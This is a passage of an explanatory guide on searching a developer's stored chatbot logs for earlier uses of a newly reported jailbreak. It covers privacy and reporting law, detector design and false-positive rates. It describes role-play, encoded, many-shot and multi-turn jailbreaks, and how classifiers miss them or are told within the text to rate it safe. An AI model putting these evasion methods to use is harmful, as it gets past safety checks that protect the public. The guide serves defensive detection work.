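OpenAI's ongoing preservation obligation ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output logs of accounts linked to website domains that the news publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

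A lawsuit about newspaper articles suspended the 30-day deletion schedule for most ChatGPT users for four and a half months. According to OpenAI, only a small, audited legal and security team could open the extra data, and only to meet legal obligations, so its safety staff could not have searched it to find out when a jailbreak was first used. A litigation hold extends a developer's searchable period only if the court and the terms of the hold allow such searches.

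The order also created a legal problem for OpenAI in Europe, because a company can rely on a "legal obligation" under the GDPR only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. It is also unclear whether a court could reach logs that a business customer holds on its own servers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed this question when DeepLearning.AI published *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

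### Using old conversations for a new search

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, companies must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If Fernway's privacy notice listed detecting misuse as a purpose, searching for a newly discovered jailbreak serves the same purpose with a better detector. This is probably the most common situation.

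If the notice mentioned only providing the service, Fernway has to consider the factors in Article 6(4): the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for users, and safeguards such as encryption. It also has to tell users about the new purpose before starting the search. An announcement during an investigation might prompt the attackers to delete their chats, which is a good reason to put the purpose in the notice now.

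The GDPR has stricter rules for special-category data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals things such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation (discussed in European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*) unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so a billion conversations will contain a great deal of such data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk without separating them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive.

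The exceptions don't fit a search well. A company can rely on explicit consent only if it asked for it clearly. The exception for substantial public interest must be based on national or EU law. The UK has such a law for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but EU countries differ. This looks like the weakest part of the legal case for a search in Europe. Routine misuse monitoring has the same weakness, so a developer that already scans its European traffic wouldn't be taking on an entirely new risk.

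The EU may change some of this. On 21 October 2026 its member governments agreed a negotiating position on a package that would amend the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the text includes an exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. That exception might cover a search of stored conversations, depending on the final wording.

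A proposed Article 88 bis would also list legitimate interests as a possible basis for processing personal data to develop and run AI. TecnoAndroid reports that developing or running an AI system would not by itself count as a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data. But The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's view that companies would in effect have a presumption in their favour. Fernway can name a concrete interest under either reading, so this article matters less to it than the exception for sensitive data.

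The GDPR would still apply to Fernway if it replaced account names with codes before the search, under both the current and proposed rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that under a proposed Article 25a, coded data could not count as personal data for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone, but Fernway holds the list that connects codes to accounts.

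None of these proposals is law, so a search run today has to satisfy the existing GDPR. Negotiations were still to begin in the autumn, and the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position.

In the United States, the search itself is easier to justify legally. The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation, but FindLaw's *Unlawful access to stored communications* reproduces an exception for conduct authorised by the company providing the service. So Fernway can authorise its own engineers to search its servers. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1061* describes the offence as aimed at hackers and corporate spies.

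The Wiretap Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021), prohibits intercepting communications. Most courts define interception as capturing a message during transmission, so the Act applies more to the real-time classifiers and to how Fernway made the log than to a search a month later. It also exempts a provider's staff when they do what is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's "rights or property", and it exempts a party to the communication. A developer can argue that it is a party to conversations with its own chatbot.

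These exceptions are harder to rely on when another business, such as a shop, uses Fernway's model in the chat window on its website. Visitors think they are talking to the shop, so Fernway may look like an eavesdropper. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* describes a split among courts applying California's wiretap law. Some judges consider whether the AI vendor acts as an extension of the business, while others consider whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it hasn't. Under the capability test, a retrospective search is evidence against Fernway, because it shows that Fernway can use the shop's conversations for its own purposes and has done so.

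### Letting people read the matches

Someone has to read the conversations that a detector marks. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits processing to what is necessary, so reviewers should see the marked passage before the whole conversation, and the account name only after they confirm a match. Fernway should also record who opened what, because the accountability principle requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

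In the United States, whether a company may search health data depends mainly on its contract with the customer. A hospital covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, must sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient information for it. The company may use that information only as the agreement permits or the law requires. An agreement may permit use for the company's own "proper management and administration", which might cover a security search. If the agreement lacks that clause, Fernway needs the hospital's permission before anybody reads a match.

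Sharing text outside the company brings in a different part of the Stored Communications Act. Section 2702, which FindLaw also reproduces, prohibits providers that serve the public from disclosing the contents of communications, with a few exceptions. Reviewers hired to work under Fernway's direction are probably fine. Another AI developer, a university laboratory or a government agency needs an exception, and each has problems:

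- A provider may disclose contents to protect its own "rights or property". Stolen credentials and unpaid usage fit this easily. Weapons instructions given to a paying customer threaten the public more than they threaten Fernway's property.
- It may give law enforcement contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A retrospective search is deliberate, so this is a poor fit.
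- It may disclose in good faith to a government body in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A month-old conversation qualifies only if the danger may still be current.
- It may disclose with the user's consent, which makes the wording of the terms of service important.

It is also unsettled whether Section 2702 applies to chatbots at all. The Act protects messages in "electronic storage", which it defines as temporary storage incidental to transmission or storage for backup. On a natural reading, a misuse log is neither. The Act also covers remote processing services, but only where the provider isn't authorised to access the contents for anything beyond storage and processing. Developers usually reserve the right to check chats for misuse, so this part of the Act may not apply to them either. A California appeals court relied on similar reasoning against Snap and Meta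 in 2024. MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025) reports that the companies told the state's Supreme Court that the statute was not ambiguous.

Most commentators think the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and that a prompt is no different. She also cites a federal warrant to OpenAI that relied on the Act, although she admits the agent may have copied the language from a template. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably covered. A developer should act as if the Act applies, because it will have lost little by sharing less text if that turns out to be wrong.

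### Keeping the matches and answering deletion requests

Once the search ends, Fernway no longer has a reason to keep the unmarked conversations and should let them expire. It can delete false matches as soon as a reviewer rejects them. Fernway needs the confirmed uses to close accounts, defend itself in court and support any official report, and each of these purposes has its own storage period. A list of accounts that tried to write malware may also count as data about criminal offences, which companies may process in the EU only where the law specifically authorises it.

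Some users will ask the company to delete their data during the search. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can demand erasure when, for example, the company no longer needs the data, or when she objects to its use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company must respond without undue delay, normally within a month. People who misused the model have a motive to ask, but so do people who regret sharing personal details, such as those of a divorce.

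A workable approach is to run the detector on those conversations first, within a day or two, and delete everything the detector doesn't mark. For a confirmed use, Fernway can refuse if it needs the text for legal claims or can show compelling grounds. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced, reserved the right to keep processing data after an objection on either ground.

American litigation rules can require a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. Once a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, federal courts can penalise it for losing relevant electronic records. If Fernway's search connects a jailbreak to an attack with known victims, its lawyers should keep that evidence even if it is due for deletion under the company's ordinary schedule.

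A stored list of everyone who used a particular prompt is also useful to the police. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI could find one account by its prompt, it could presumably list every account that entered that prompt. She compares this with geofence warrants, which police use to get a list of the phones near a crime scene. After Google began to comply with these warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A developer that publicises its ability to search old conversations should expect similar requests, which is another reason to keep the list short.

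### Reporting what the search finds

Searches typically find that a few users got prohibited text out of the model. None of the three main regimes for frontier AI requires a report of this, because their reporting rules cover harm or, in some cases, a security breach or a loss of control.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after theft of model weights or loss of control | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
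| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Legal duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

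California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a gang used a jailbreak to extort a dozen companies, that probably wouldn't qualify, but it might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories agree to keep incident records for at least five years.

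The reporting deadlines run from discovery of the incident or of the model's part in it, so a search can trigger a deadline for an incident that happened months ago. If Fernway confirms on 15 September that the instructions it gave out on 17 August contributed to a death, it has until 25 September to report under the EU code. Its lawyers should therefore see each serious match on the day a reviewer confirms it, instead of waiting for the final count.

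The GDPR sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches. It would apply if the jailbreak had exposed somebody else's data, for example by getting an assistant to reveal another customer's files, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council's proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches.

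A developer may still want to notify a government when the law doesn't require it. In the United States, Section 2702 also restricts giving the government customer records without a warrant or an exception, even when the records contain no text. Fernway can describe the method and report the number of uses, their dates and how much of the traffic the search covered without identifying any customer. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a search couldn't read a fifth of the traffic, telling officials that nobody had used a dangerous jailbreak would come close to making such a statement.

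## Building a detector from one known jailbreak

Fernway's engineers have 1.12 billion stored conversations to search and one example of the jailbreak, which an outside researcher sent in. Suppose it is a role-play prompt of about 300 words that tells the model to answer as an invented character and open every answer with a set phrase, then ends with a request for prohibited instructions. All three August conversations used this method with different wording, though the engineers don't know this when they start. The 17 August prompt had 20 words changed, the 9 August prompt was reworded throughout, and the 4 August prompt was in Portuguese.

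Engineers first separate the jailbreak's method from the request it carries. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreak detection from the University of California, Berkeley, calls these parts the exploit and the payload. People reuse one exploit with many payloads. If the reported example uses role-play to ask for malware and the engineers leave that request in, the detector will flag ordinary questions about malware and may miss the same role-play when someone uses it to ask about poisons. In the Berkeley tests, a small language model split prompts correctly 95% of the time, though an engineer with a single example can do it by hand.

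### Exact text, pattern rules and hashes

The narrowest detector looks for the exploit's exact characters. Engineers first convert all the text to lower case, remove extra spaces and replace look-alike letters, so that one odd character doesn't hide a copy. Fernway's conversations average 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and total about 9 terabytes of text. A machine that scans a gigabyte a second can search them in two and a half hours at negligible cost.

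Searching for each distinctive sentence separately is better than searching for the whole exploit, which finds only verbatim copies and would miss all three August conversations. If the exploit has 25 sentences, at least five of them must be intact in the 17 August version, which changed 20 words.

Pattern rules, which programmers call regular expressions, allow gaps and alternatives. A rule might look for any instruction to play a character, followed within 200 words by any instruction about how to begin the answer. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such rules and revise them to catch known jailbreaks without flagging harmless prompts. Rules built from one example of each of several jailbreak strategies cut successful attacks more than fifteenfold on new prompts that used the same strategies. The rules did much worse on altered versions,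 such as a request in Morse code when the known example used a different cipher.

Piet and colleagues used pattern rules based on stock phrases to search for universal jailbreaks among prompts posted on internet forums. The rules picked out 318 prompts, of which 223 were universal jailbreaks. The researchers then labelled the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand and found 715 more, so the rules had caught less than a quarter of the jailbreaks.

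Near-duplicate hashing measures how much wording two texts share. Engineers cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the two sets of runs, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different five-word runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no run in common. Fernway's 300-word exploit has 296 five-word runs. If a variant changes 20 words, spaced well apart, each change alters five runs, so the two texts share 196 runs and each has 100 that the other lacks. Changing 7% of the words therefore halves the similarity, to 196 / 396, or about 0.49.

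Comparing whole sets for a billion conversations would be slow, so MinHash shrinks each set to a short signature. A hash function turns every run into a random-looking number, and the signature keeps only the smallest. Two texts have the same smallest number with probability J. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching entries estimates J with a standard error of about 0.04, and the signature takes up about half a kilobyte. An alternative, SimHash, hashes every run to 64 bits and sets each bit of the text's fingerprint to the majority value across the runs, so similar texts get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits.

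Engineers should hash each message separately. A 1,500-word conversation that contains the exploit word for word scores only about 0.2 against it, because most of the conversation's runs come from the rest of the chat. With a per-message threshold of 0.4, hashing would probably find the 17 August conversation. The reworded prompt from 9 August would score close to zero, and the Portuguese one exactly zero.

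### Embedding similarity

To find rewordings, the detector has to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Engineers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

For the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the numerator is 8 and each square root is 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. A text compared with itself scores 1. The detector flags any message whose cosine with the known exploit is above a threshold, which engineers have to set separately for each embedding model. It should find the 9 August conversation and, if the model handles many languages, probably the Portuguese attempt too.

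In *JailbreakHunter*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations with a tool that compares each user message with 666 jailbreak prompts people had posted online and shows the closest matches. One of the experts who tried it found a role-play prompt that shared keywords with the posted prompts but no long stretch of text, so a hash would probably have missed it.

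Embeddings capture the subject and setting of a text as well as its method. Many people write fiction with chatbots, so many innocent messages will be fairly close to any role-play jailbreak. An exploit can also get lost in a long message, so engineers should embed long messages in overlapping pieces and keep the highest score. Text that many conversations share also causes problems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, that looks for unfamiliar misuse and removes shared template text before embedding anything. Fernway should do the same with the standing instructions that a business customer adds to all its conversations.

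Encoded text is harder to detect because the vector of a message in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, carries little of the message's meaning. Fernway can decode common encodings first, but not a cipher the attacker invented. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the performance of a simple embedding-based classifier dropped about as much on altered jailbreaks as that of the pattern rules.

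### Classifiers and language-model judges

A classifier learns from examples which features matter, so it doesn't have to rely on a single similarity score. However, a ready-made safety classifier won't work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta. Llama Guard blocked 72% of unsafe prompts when they were plainly worded, but only 50% when they were wrapped in a role-play template, 20% when disguised as code and 12% when encoded in Base64. Fernway's own classifiers have already failed on this jailbreak, which is why the search is needed.

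The engineers therefore have to train a classifier on the jailbreak itself, usually by fine-tuning an existing small model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning was the best of the five methods that Peng and colleagues compared. Given one example of each strategy, it cut successful attacks by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions. At the second rate, a search would miss about one in sixteen successful uses of an altered version. Fernway will probably get worse results, because the innocent prompts in those tests came from a public collection that its curators had already filtered for inappropriate content. The classifier had also trained on prompts from that collection, so it could tell innocent prompts from jailbreaks more easily than it could on real traffic.

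The broadest detector is a general-purpose language model used as a judge. It reads the whole conversation and the written rule for first use, then decides whether the conversation fits the rule. A good judge can recognise translations and rewordings that no engineer thought of, because it works from a description of the method. It works better with examples, and Peng and colleagues gave theirs the five known jailbreaks most similar to each prompt. But a judge costs perhaps fifty times as much as an embedding.

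The text under review can also mislead the judge. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with fabricated exchanges, and Peng and colleagues got such prompts past a safety classifier by adding an instruction to each exchange to assess it as safe. A stored conversation containing a similar instruction might fool Fernway's judge a month later. A separate pattern rule should mark every message that appears to address a classifier or reviewer, and a person should read those messages.

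### Turning one example into a training set

Nobody can train a useful classifier on one example, so engineers have a language model write more. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation:

1. The model reads the known jailbreak and summarises its strategy.
2. It writes a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers write the opening of its answer for it, because it might otherwise refuse.
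3. It repeats this until there are 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over many harmful requests.
4. The researchers train the classifier on these attempts together with innocent prompts.

Using 1,000 variants of the known example, instead of repeating that one example, cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier from 12% to about 1.3%. Pattern rules and embeddings also improved, but only by about half. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped the fine-tuned classifier somewhat and barely helped the other methods.

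These were experiments on 2024 models. When Anthropic tested the same technique in 2025, the new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. Its false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, and Anthropic thought that generating more harmless biology examples would probably fix this.

Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, and a language model works out rules for rewriting any text in that form. The system applies the rules to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier learns that the form alone isn't unsafe. Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half of them harmless. According to the company's own figures, reported by Ming and colleagues, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, and the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without people taking over.

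For Fernway, the harmless half should include requests for a pirate character who opens every answer with the same greeting, because they have the same form as the jailbreak.

Engineers writing a patch can drop any variant that no longer works on the current model, but a search needs those variants too. It covers older conversations, perhaps with an older model, and attackers probably start with cruder prompts than the one that eventually reaches a researcher. So Fernway should keep the failed variants and ask for deliberately clumsy ones.

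Real prompts are also messier than generated ones. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere collected 16,850 jailbreak prompts from public chat logs for *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) and had GPT-4 list the tactics in each. GPT-4 found about 105,000 tactics, roughly six per prompt, which fell into 5,700 distinct groups. Somebody who used Fernway's role-play in August may well have added a disclaimer, a joke and a few misspellings. The generated variants should include such mixtures, but even then they give a poor estimate of the detector's recall, because the same kind of model wrote both the training data and the test.

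Other researchers now train classifiers continuously against new attacks. The guard in *DARWIN* (2026) learns from an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods, and it caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. That is impressive for a general defence, but in a search the guard would only be a first filter, because Fernway would still have to find which marked conversations used this particular jailbreak.

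### How a detector ages

A detector that Fernway builds on 1 September has to recognise prompts from weeks earlier, when people may have used other versions of the jailbreak. Piet and colleagues measured the effect of time in the reverse case, by training detectors on old jailbreaks and testing them on newer ones.

The researchers couldn't get a company's logs, so they built ten months of artificial traffic, from February to December 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's daily votes, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws imitated novices, who mostly pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who prefer those gaining votes fastest.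 The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from dated forum posts. The researchers gave each jailbreak that lacked a harmful request one of its own. The innocent prompts came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with a chatbot.

A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then tried retraining it every week on its own labels. The current version labeled that week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. The figures below are for the whole period, with the threshold set so that the classifier flags 0.1% of innocent prompts.

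| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |

Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked only because it started from a full month of human-labelled data. With one week of labelled data, it could not flag as few as 0.1% of innocent prompts. When it flagged 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, which is about what it caught with no retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data it classified with the least confidence also made it slightly worse than no retraining. If a classifier starts with poor labels, retraining reinforces its mistakes, and Fernway, with one example and many generated variants, starts with less than a week of real data.

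Fernway could still use the idea in reverse by running the detector on the last week of August, having people check what it flags, retraining on the confirmed uses, and then moving to the week before. Piet and colleagues didn't test this, but jailbreaks changed slowly in their data, so weekly retraining might trace a method back through changes that a single detector would miss. The gain may be small over 28 days, but it would matter more for product data that goes back a year.

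The artificial traffic contains very little of a jailbreak's early stage, when a few people are trying out drafts. Piet and colleagues counted each JailbreakChat prompt as first appearing on the day its votes peaked and discarded the earlier votes, so their data begins when a jailbreak is already popular. This matters a lot because a search for first use is mostly a search of that early stage. The 3,000 website samples also come from only 76 exploits, so much of what the classifier processed each week was repetition.

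For jailbreaks unlike anything in the training data, the researchers built a second tool, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does:

1. It keeps only the prompts whose answers a moderation filter flags as harmful.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the payload.
3. The tool combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small open model. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, it counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

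A prompt that works for only one request produces the same kind of harm every time, and an exploit that doesn't work produces refusals. The tool caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer while flagging 1% of innocent prompts. In tests on two automated attacks that weren't in the training data, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attempts that got harmful answers and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. The weekly retrained classifier caught 14% and 10%.

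Replaying prompts like this would help Fernway judge a doubtful match, since it shows whether an old exploit worked. The test should use the model version named in the log, if Fernway can still run it, because an exploit that worked in August may fail on a different model. Replay doesn't show whether the exploit uses the newly discovered jailbreak, so someone still has to compare it with the written rule.

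### Searching the answers

Attackers disguise the prompt, but the answer usually contains the prohibited material in plain language and may be easier to find. Fernway can search the outputs for the set phrase that the jailbreak demands at the start of every answer, and it can run a harm classifier over the answers with a lower threshold than the real-time one uses. For weapons questions, it could adapt Anthropic's method of grading jailbreaks. Anthropic lists the details that an unguarded model often includes when answering a given question, such as a temperature or a type of protocol, and counts how many appear in the response being graded.

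People who look for jailbreaks in public chat logs rely heavily on the model's answers. *WildTeaming at Scale* kept a conversation if a moderation filter had flagged either the prompt or the answer, because the filter sometimes missed subtle prompts. It then sent each of the kept prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and retained those that drew a harmful reply.

In one *JailbreakHunter* case study, an expert narrowed a public set of a million conversations to 399 English ones with GPT-4 that contained flagged content. On the tool's map of similar conversations, 25 of the 28 in one small area had flagged answers. In the conversation the expert opened, the filter had flagged every answer from the sixth turn onwards, but not the user's sixth message. A search of the prompts alone could have found the user's second message, which the filter had flagged, but that search wouldn't have shown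 when the jailbreak began to work.

Searching for strange text doesn't seem to help find jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats in 2.2 million public conversations, using measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how much the text can be compressed. Nearly all the differences were negligible. The largest was in length, at 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

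The labels make this result less conclusive. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only if software rated both the user's text and the answer as toxic. A Base64 prompt that got a harmful answer would therefore count as a normal conversation if the software didn't recognise the prompt as toxic. So the study shows that crude jailbreaks look like ordinary chat, but it doesn't establish whether disguised ones do.

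Checking only the answers would flag too many conversations that aren't jailbreaks. To remove jailbreaks from their set of innocent prompts, Piet and colleagues had a model answer each prompt, then read the 1,200 whose answers a filter flagged. Only 54 were jailbreaks. Checking only the answers would also miss failed attempts, such as the one refused on 4 August, and a harm classifier would probably not flag the textbook material from 9 August. Fernway should mark a conversation if the prompt closely matches the exploit, or if it matches loosely and the answer contains prohibited material.

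### Grouping requests before matching

When attackers spread a jailbreak over several messages or requests, the engineers have to collect the related records before they run a detector. How they collect them depends on the jailbreak.

A detector for a gradual attack such as Crescendo needs to examine the whole conversation. Jin and colleagues joined all of a user's messages into one text to place the conversation on their map, and also scored every message separately. One of their experts found a user who sent a role-play prompt, got no harmful answer, sent the same prompt again and succeeded. Fernway could run its harm classifier on each answer, flag conversations in which the score rises, and have the judge read those from the beginning.

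In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attempts are near copies of one another, so MinHash groups them well. If an account sent 300 nearly identical requests in an hour and the model refused 299 of them, the requests were probably an attack. A company's software may also send the same template thousands of times a day, but the model answers nearly all of those requests.

Grouping conversations by account over the whole searchable period catches misuse that is spread out over time. Anthropic expects that someone seeking serious help with a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and grouping by day might show only a few odd questions at a time. Attackers who spread the work over several accounts are harder to find, but accounts that send nearly the same exploit text in the same week are worth linking, and hashes find them with little computation.

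A search for earlier uses of a jailbreak shouldn't require a group of similar conversations to reach a minimum size before staff review it, because the first user may be the only one for days. Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in its training data, groups the most distant conversations by similarity, and sends staff only the groups with at least 30 members. That minimum is sensible for finding new trends, but it could exclude the first use of a jailbreak.

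There is much less evidence about how well these methods detect jailbreaks that take several turns. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks, and the tactics in *WildTeaming at Scale* came only from single-turn conversations. Peng and colleagues did test Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. If Fernway's jailbreak needed several turns, Fernway should assume a lower recall than these studies found for single prompts.

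### What the search costs

Running the judge on every stored conversation would be too expensive, so the engineers search in two stages. A cheap method reads all the conversations and marks a small fraction, and the judge reads only those. For example, embedding might cost $0.02 per million tokens and the judge $1 per million, with the embedding stage marking one conversation in 10,000.

| Step | Conversations | Tokens | Cost |
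|---|---|---|---|
| Embed everything | 1.12 billion | 2.24 trillion | $44,800 |
| Judge the marked conversations | 112,000 | 224 million | $224 |
| For comparison: judge everything | 1.12 billion | 2.24 trillion | $2.24 million |

The two stages together cost about $45,000, and the judge accounts for half of one percent of that, so the engineers can afford a loose threshold in the first stage. Marking ten times as many conversations would raise the judge's cost to $2,240 and would probably catch more rewordings of the jailbreak, though most of the marked conversations would be innocent and people would have to read some of those the judge flags. The judge can also read a user's entire account. An account with 300 conversations in the period has 600,000 tokens, which costs 60 cents to read.

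Cutting conversations into overlapping pieces raises the cost of embedding. If every token falls into two pieces, the first stage costs $89,600. Fernway pays this only once per search if it keeps the vectors until the search ends. A vector of 768 four-byte numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so storing one vector per conversation takes 3.4 terabytes, and storing several takes a few times that. When reviewers confirm a new variant, engineers can embed that one prompt and compare it with the stored vectors at almost no cost.

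Hashes and pattern rules take so little compute that Fernway should run them first, on the day the report arrives. Any early uses they find are real examples, which are better training data than generated ones.

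## Separating real uses from false matches

Suppose Fernway's embedding search wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000, or 112,000 of its 1.12 billion stored conversations. Suppose also that the jailbreak caught on in the second half of August, so the stored traffic contains 200 real uses, and that the search finds 90% of them. Only 180 of the roughly 112,180 flagged conversations, or 0.16%, would then be real uses.

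### Why rare events swamp a good detector

Bayes' theorem, the rule for reasoning back from a test result to its cause, gives the share of marks that are real:

real share = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all conversations that are true uses, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Fernway's p is 200 in 1.12 billion, or one in 5.6 million. So p × r is about 0.00000016, while f is 0.0001, more than 600 times larger. Perfect recall would raise the share of flagged conversations that are true uses only from 0.16% to 0.18%. To raise that share much further, Fernway has to lower f.

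People tend to forget about p, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to break-ins on a small computer network. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false, though his evidence about operators came from settings such as power stations and paper mills.

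Fernway's true uses are about 110 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions, and detectors have not improved nearly enough to make up for that. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions as low as 1 in 1,000.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, because malicious commands are rare. The paper recommends accepting the false positives and having analysts sort through them, since a stricter detector might miss real attacks. This is good advice for Fernway's embedding search, because no later step can recover a conversation that the search missed. But Fernway's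 reviewers can't read 112,000 private conversations, so software has to do most of the sorting.

### Why the oldest mark is useless as a date

False marks distort the date of first use more than the number of uses. Fernway's search produces 4,000 false marks a day, or about one every 22 seconds. The searchable period starts at midnight on 4 August, so the oldest mark will probably come from the first minute of that day, even if nobody used the jailbreak until 31 August. If Fernway had frozen deletion on 8 September, the surviving records would begin on 9 August, and the oldest mark would probably come from the first minute of that day instead.

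A team can still estimate the number of real uses when most marks are false. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, Fernway would have 1,120 false marks and 180 real ones. If reviewers read 100 of these 1,300 at random, they would find about 14 real uses and could estimate the total at 180, give or take 45. But there is only a 1 in 13 chance that their sample includes the oldest real use. To be sure of finding it, they have to read the marks in order, starting with the oldest, until they reach a real one.

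The table shows how many false marks would be older than the conversation at 09:12 on 17 August, in which the model gave prohibited instructions.

| False-positive rate | False marks | Real share of marks | Time between false marks | False marks before 17 August, 09:12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 112,000 | 0.16% | 22 seconds | 53,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1,120 | 14% | 36 minutes | 535 |
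| 1 in 100 million | 11 | 94% | 2.5 days | 5 |

Even with a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million, the oldest mark is almost certainly false. A 6% error hardly matters when counting uses, but it would put the first use about eleven days too early. Somebody therefore has to read the oldest marks before Fernway reports any date, and even that may not show whether they are real. In 2014, investigators who searched old network records for attacks using the Heartbleed software flaw disagreed about whether an early match was real.

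### The rates that current classifiers reach

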